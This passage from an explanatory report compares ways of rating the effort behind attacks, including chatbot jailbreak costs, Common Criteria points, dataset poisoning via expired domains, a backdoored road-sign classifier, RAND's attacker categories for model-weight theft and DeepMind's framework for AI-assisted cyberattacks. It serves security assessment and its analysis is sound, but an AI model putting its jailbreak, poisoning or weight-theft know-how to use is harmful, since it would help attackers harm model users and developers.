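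Ehghaghi and colleagues believe the main fault in the original tests of such defences was incomplete accounting, because the testers treated all queries as requiring equal effort. That explains part of the problem, but better accounting wouldn't have helped much here because the testers hadn't tried the attacks that later succeeded. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't design attacks to counter particular defences, and they acknowledge that doing so would probably lower their estimates. Their estimate of 41 trillion operations for Tulu 3 is therefore an upper bound, like FAR.AI's $58.

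Publishing an attack also spares everyone else the cost of developing it. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a publicly available jailbreak written for the previous version of the model worked unchanged.

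## Rating attackers by time, skill and money

Estimates of the cost of breaking a chatbot mostly leave out skill, because a beginner can't buy two years of experience at a fixed price. Access is just as hard to price. Mainstream computer security has an older method that gives points for time, skill and access instead of converting everything into dollars.

### Points for each kind of effort

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) is a manual for laboratories that test the security of products such as smart cards. The developer names the kind of attacker the product should withstand. The laboratory then looks for attacks and uses five factors to score the effort each one takes, called its attack potential. The values below are from the November 2022 edition, which Common Criteria (2025) was still correcting in October 2025.

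| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
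| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert can also devise new attacks. Critical knowledge is information that only a few of the developer's staff have. The window of opportunity is easy if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and difficult if they need at least a month or at least 100 copies. Specialised equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's power use, takes some effort to get.

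The laboratory adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. To pass the most demanding test, a product must withstand every attack of up to 24 points, so it fails if a single 21-point attack succeeds.

The manual's example is an attacker who guesses a PIN at an unguarded terminal. The shortest PINs have four different digits that don't form a sequence, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so the attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman with ordinary equipment could do this within days, which gives a total of 1 point. Common Criteria describes that as below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. The example also assumes "easy" access, which should have added another point. These mistakes make no difference here, but higher up the scale a single point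 can separate a pass from a fail.

### Rating the purchase of expired domains

The same points can describe the attack on image datasets that costs $60 a year in domain rental. The scores below are illustrative, not official.

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two working days to find the domains and set up a server | 1 |
| Expertise | Someone who can write scripts and run a server | 3 |
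| Knowledge | Anyone can download the list of image addresses | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Anyone can buy an expired domain | 0 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | 4 (Basic) |

The total rises to 5 if the attacker needs one more week, to 7 if the attack takes an expert instead of a proficient person, and to 8 with both changes. All of these totals are still Basic. An attack by a proficient person would have to take more than a month to reach the next level, which starts at 10 points.

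The total depends much more on whether waiting counts as elapsed time. An attacker who will accept any victim waits a few days, because people download LAION-400M about ten times a month. An attacker who wants to poison one particular company's next download might wait more than six months. Counting that wait adds 19 points and brings the total to 22, which is High, although the attacker only has to pay the rent during that time. The manual's definition of elapsed time includes the time needed to sustain the attack, so an evaluator could reasonably choose either total.

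Fees aren't one of the five factors, so the total would be the same if the domains cost $600. Spending would change the total only if the attacker had to buy something so expensive that the evaluator classed it as bespoke equipment.

### Different weights, different answers

Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets laboratories adjust them. Other schemes use the same factors but weight them differently. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association that writes standards for secure chips, the smart-card scheme scores each attack twice, once for devising it and once for repeating it on another card. More than four months of work scores 6 points if spent on devising the attack and 10 if spent on repeating it. The higher score for repetition makes sense for a card issuer, because slow repetition protects every customer's card.

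The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, uses almost the same points as the Common Criteria manual but has fewer steps for time. It scores any time between one and six months at 17 points. Taking five weeks instead of four therefore adds 13 points to an attack's score under the car standard, but only 3 under Common Criteria.

In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) rate an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check of its own software. The first person to do this needs months and scores 27, so the standard rates the attack as very unlikely to be feasible. Someone who copies the published method needs about a week and scores 11, which gives the highest feasibility rating. The score is 21 if the copier has to do it unnoticed in a stranger's car. Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks for the person who copies them, because cars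 can stay on the road for more than a decade, which gives methods time to spread. Chatbots change much faster than cars, though published jailbreaks also spread much faster than methods for attacking car hardware.

They also report complaints from within the industry that the points produce inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

### Points or dollars?

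Points can rate things that have no market price. For example, information that only a few employees know is worth 11 points. An attacker might bribe one of them, but nobody can look up what that would cost. To assign points, the evaluator also has to state what skill and access an attack takes, which most dollar estimates for attacks on models leave out.

Points don't measure money consistently. Specialised equipment and a month of work both score 4 points, but Breier and Hou note that equipment for disrupting a chip's power supply costs as little as tens of dollars, while a month of work at $400 a day costs about $8,400.

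Adding up the points can also hide what would stop the attack. A layman who keeps trying for five months scores 15, and so does an expert (6 points) who needs two weeks (2) and sensitive internal documents (7). Changing the system every few weeks would probably stop only the layman, and guarding the documents would stop only the expert.

The total also covers only the attacker's effort. Common Criteria treats motivation separately, partly because the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. Unlike a cost in dollars, a score of 15 can't be compared with a criminal's likely income.

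Breier and Hou propose a way to compare two attacks without adding up scores. One attack makes another irrelevant if it does at least as much damage and needs no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment. For example, blurring the logo on a phishing page needs no more of these than computing gradients against the same detector. If both attacks would fool visitors equally well, a company can ignore the gradient attack until it has dealt with blurred logos, and then compare again.

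The method can't rank every pair of attacks. If a beginner needs three months for something an expert can do in a day, someone still has to decide how to weigh skill against time. Assigning points is one rough way to do this, and using wages is another.

### Scores for attacks on machine learning

A few researchers have applied such ratings to machine learning or to systems that depend on it. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, follows the car standard but leaves out elapsed time and redefines the window of opportunity as the attacker's distance from the car. These criteria suit an attacker who points a light at a camera, but they wouldn't account for weeks of preparation on a substitute model.

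*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) rates its attack on all five factors. The attack scores 8 points, 13 fewer than a version in which the attacker must know how the target works, and this raises the feasibility rating by two levels. Knowledge is worth at most 11 points, so the new attack must also score lower on at least one other factor. Still, a rating can depend heavily on how much knowledge the researchers assume, which is the same problem critics see in research on adversarial examples.

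Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure effort instead of estimating it. They planted a backdoor in a small classifier of German road signs by poisoning half of its training images, which cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%. They recorded the attacker's effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, and the share of processor and memory the attack used. They concluded that these measurements can't be combined into a single value because they have no common unit.

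Even the separate numbers are hard to interpret. Choosing a trigger pattern and training a helper model each count as one step. The 1,037 seconds include training the classifier, which the victim would normally do. The numbers also leave out the attacker's largest burden, which is first getting poisoned images into half of somebody else's dataset.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses DREAD, which scores an attack out of ten on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. All 16 jailbreaks scored between 5 and 9 on exploitability, the criterion closest to the attacker's effort. The eight that require perfect knowledge of the model averaged about 7, and the eight that don't averaged 7.6. Scores this close aren't much use for deciding which attacks to defend against first, especially since Ehghaghi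 and colleagues found that a gradient attack could need almost 13 times as much computation as a template.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) describes a score whose weights come from security experts' rankings of attack features by importance. The weights are still opinions, but readers can find out whose opinions they are.

### RAND's five categories

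RAND, an American research organisation, rated attackers instead of attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how AI companies can protect their models from theft. The report defines five "operational capacities" by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
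| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | State support, such as legal cover |
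| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can. Rating them by money alone would miss much of the difference between categories. A millionaire could match a crime syndicate's budget right away, but not its experience or infrastructure.

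A single scale doesn't fit every attacker, though. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but can already reach sensitive files. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. This grouping is useful for a security budget, but it reflects the defender's costs more than the attacker's.

RAND also explains why a price can mislead when the attacker is a state. Someone might estimate that a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for one more attack and can reuse the method many times. Some powerful tools are also cheap for everyone, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

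RAND asked experts to rate how feasible 38 ways of stealing a model's weights were for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). In RAND's results table, distillation scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. Two years later, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude through thousands of fake accounts. The experts were judging whether distillation helps to steal the weights, and a student model has its own weights, so the accusation doesn't contradict their scores. But the low scores did not mean that distillation would be rare.

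In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same categories to the theft of research ideas and know-how. They asked experts to rate 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge, and took comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so an attacker's budget or team size matters much less.

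### When an AI agent does the work

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) lists the degree of automation as a factor in the cost of an attack, because automation reduces the manual work left to do. AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require an expert.

An attack that takes an expert three months and needs nothing else unusual scores 10 + 6 = 16 points, which is Moderate. If an agent lets a proficient person finish the attack within a week, the score drops to 1 + 3 = 4, which is Basic. The lower score assumes that anyone can use the agent, so it counts as standard equipment. A model that its developer gives only to selected customers would probably count as bespoke, which adds 7 points and brings the total to 11. A jailbreak or a stolen account would remove those 7 points.

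RAND's categories hold up better in one respect, because they are defined by what a team of people could do. If one person's agents can do what ten professionals could do in several months, the operation still belongs in OC3. But it may cost far less than $1 million, in which case the table's budgets would no longer show which attackers can afford which operations.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, developed a method at Google DeepMind for tracking this change. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is a "cost collapse" in the steps that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. Their method borrows an idea from the way economists measure inflation, which is to follow the price of a fixed basket of goods. Here the basket contains typical attacks. The researchers:

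1. analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing;
2. split the attacks into stages, from researching the target to the final theft or damage, and used past incidents and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most;
3. test whether AI makes those stages faster, more reliable, easier for less skilled people or easier to repeat on many targets;
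4. aim to combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model.

Bottlenecks matter because speeding up an easy stage saves little time. Suppose a phishing campaign takes 20 hours to research victims, 10 to write messages, 10 to build a fake page and 40 to turn stolen logins into cash. If AI cuts the research and writing time by 90%, it saves 27 of the 80 hours, or about a third. Cutting the cash-out time by 90% would save 36 hours.

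In a test on 50 hacking challenges, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 6 of the 10 easiest and 5 of the other 40. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, rather than giving them new abilities. That result is from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. By 2026, Zhipu was trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable. To estimate an attack's cost from the number of challenges solved, researchers also need to know how long people take on the same challenges, and the framework includes tests with human experts to measure this.

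Once someone has designed an automated attack on a model, running it can cost very little. At $10 per million tokens, the attack in *S1-Evo* costs about a cent per target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a second language model to revise their jailbreaks, which cost no more than that. A person paid $400 for an eight-hour day costs more than a cent per second.

Cheap labour helps an attacker much less when the main obstacles aren't time and skill. An attack that needs critical inside knowledge and difficult access scores 21 points even if an agent reduces the points for time, expertise and equipment to zero, so it would still be rated High. The phishers who faced the commercial detector in 2022 had a milder version of this problem. An agent could have made them a thousand versions of a fake page in an afternoon, but they would still have had to put the pages online and wait to find out which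 ones the detector missed.
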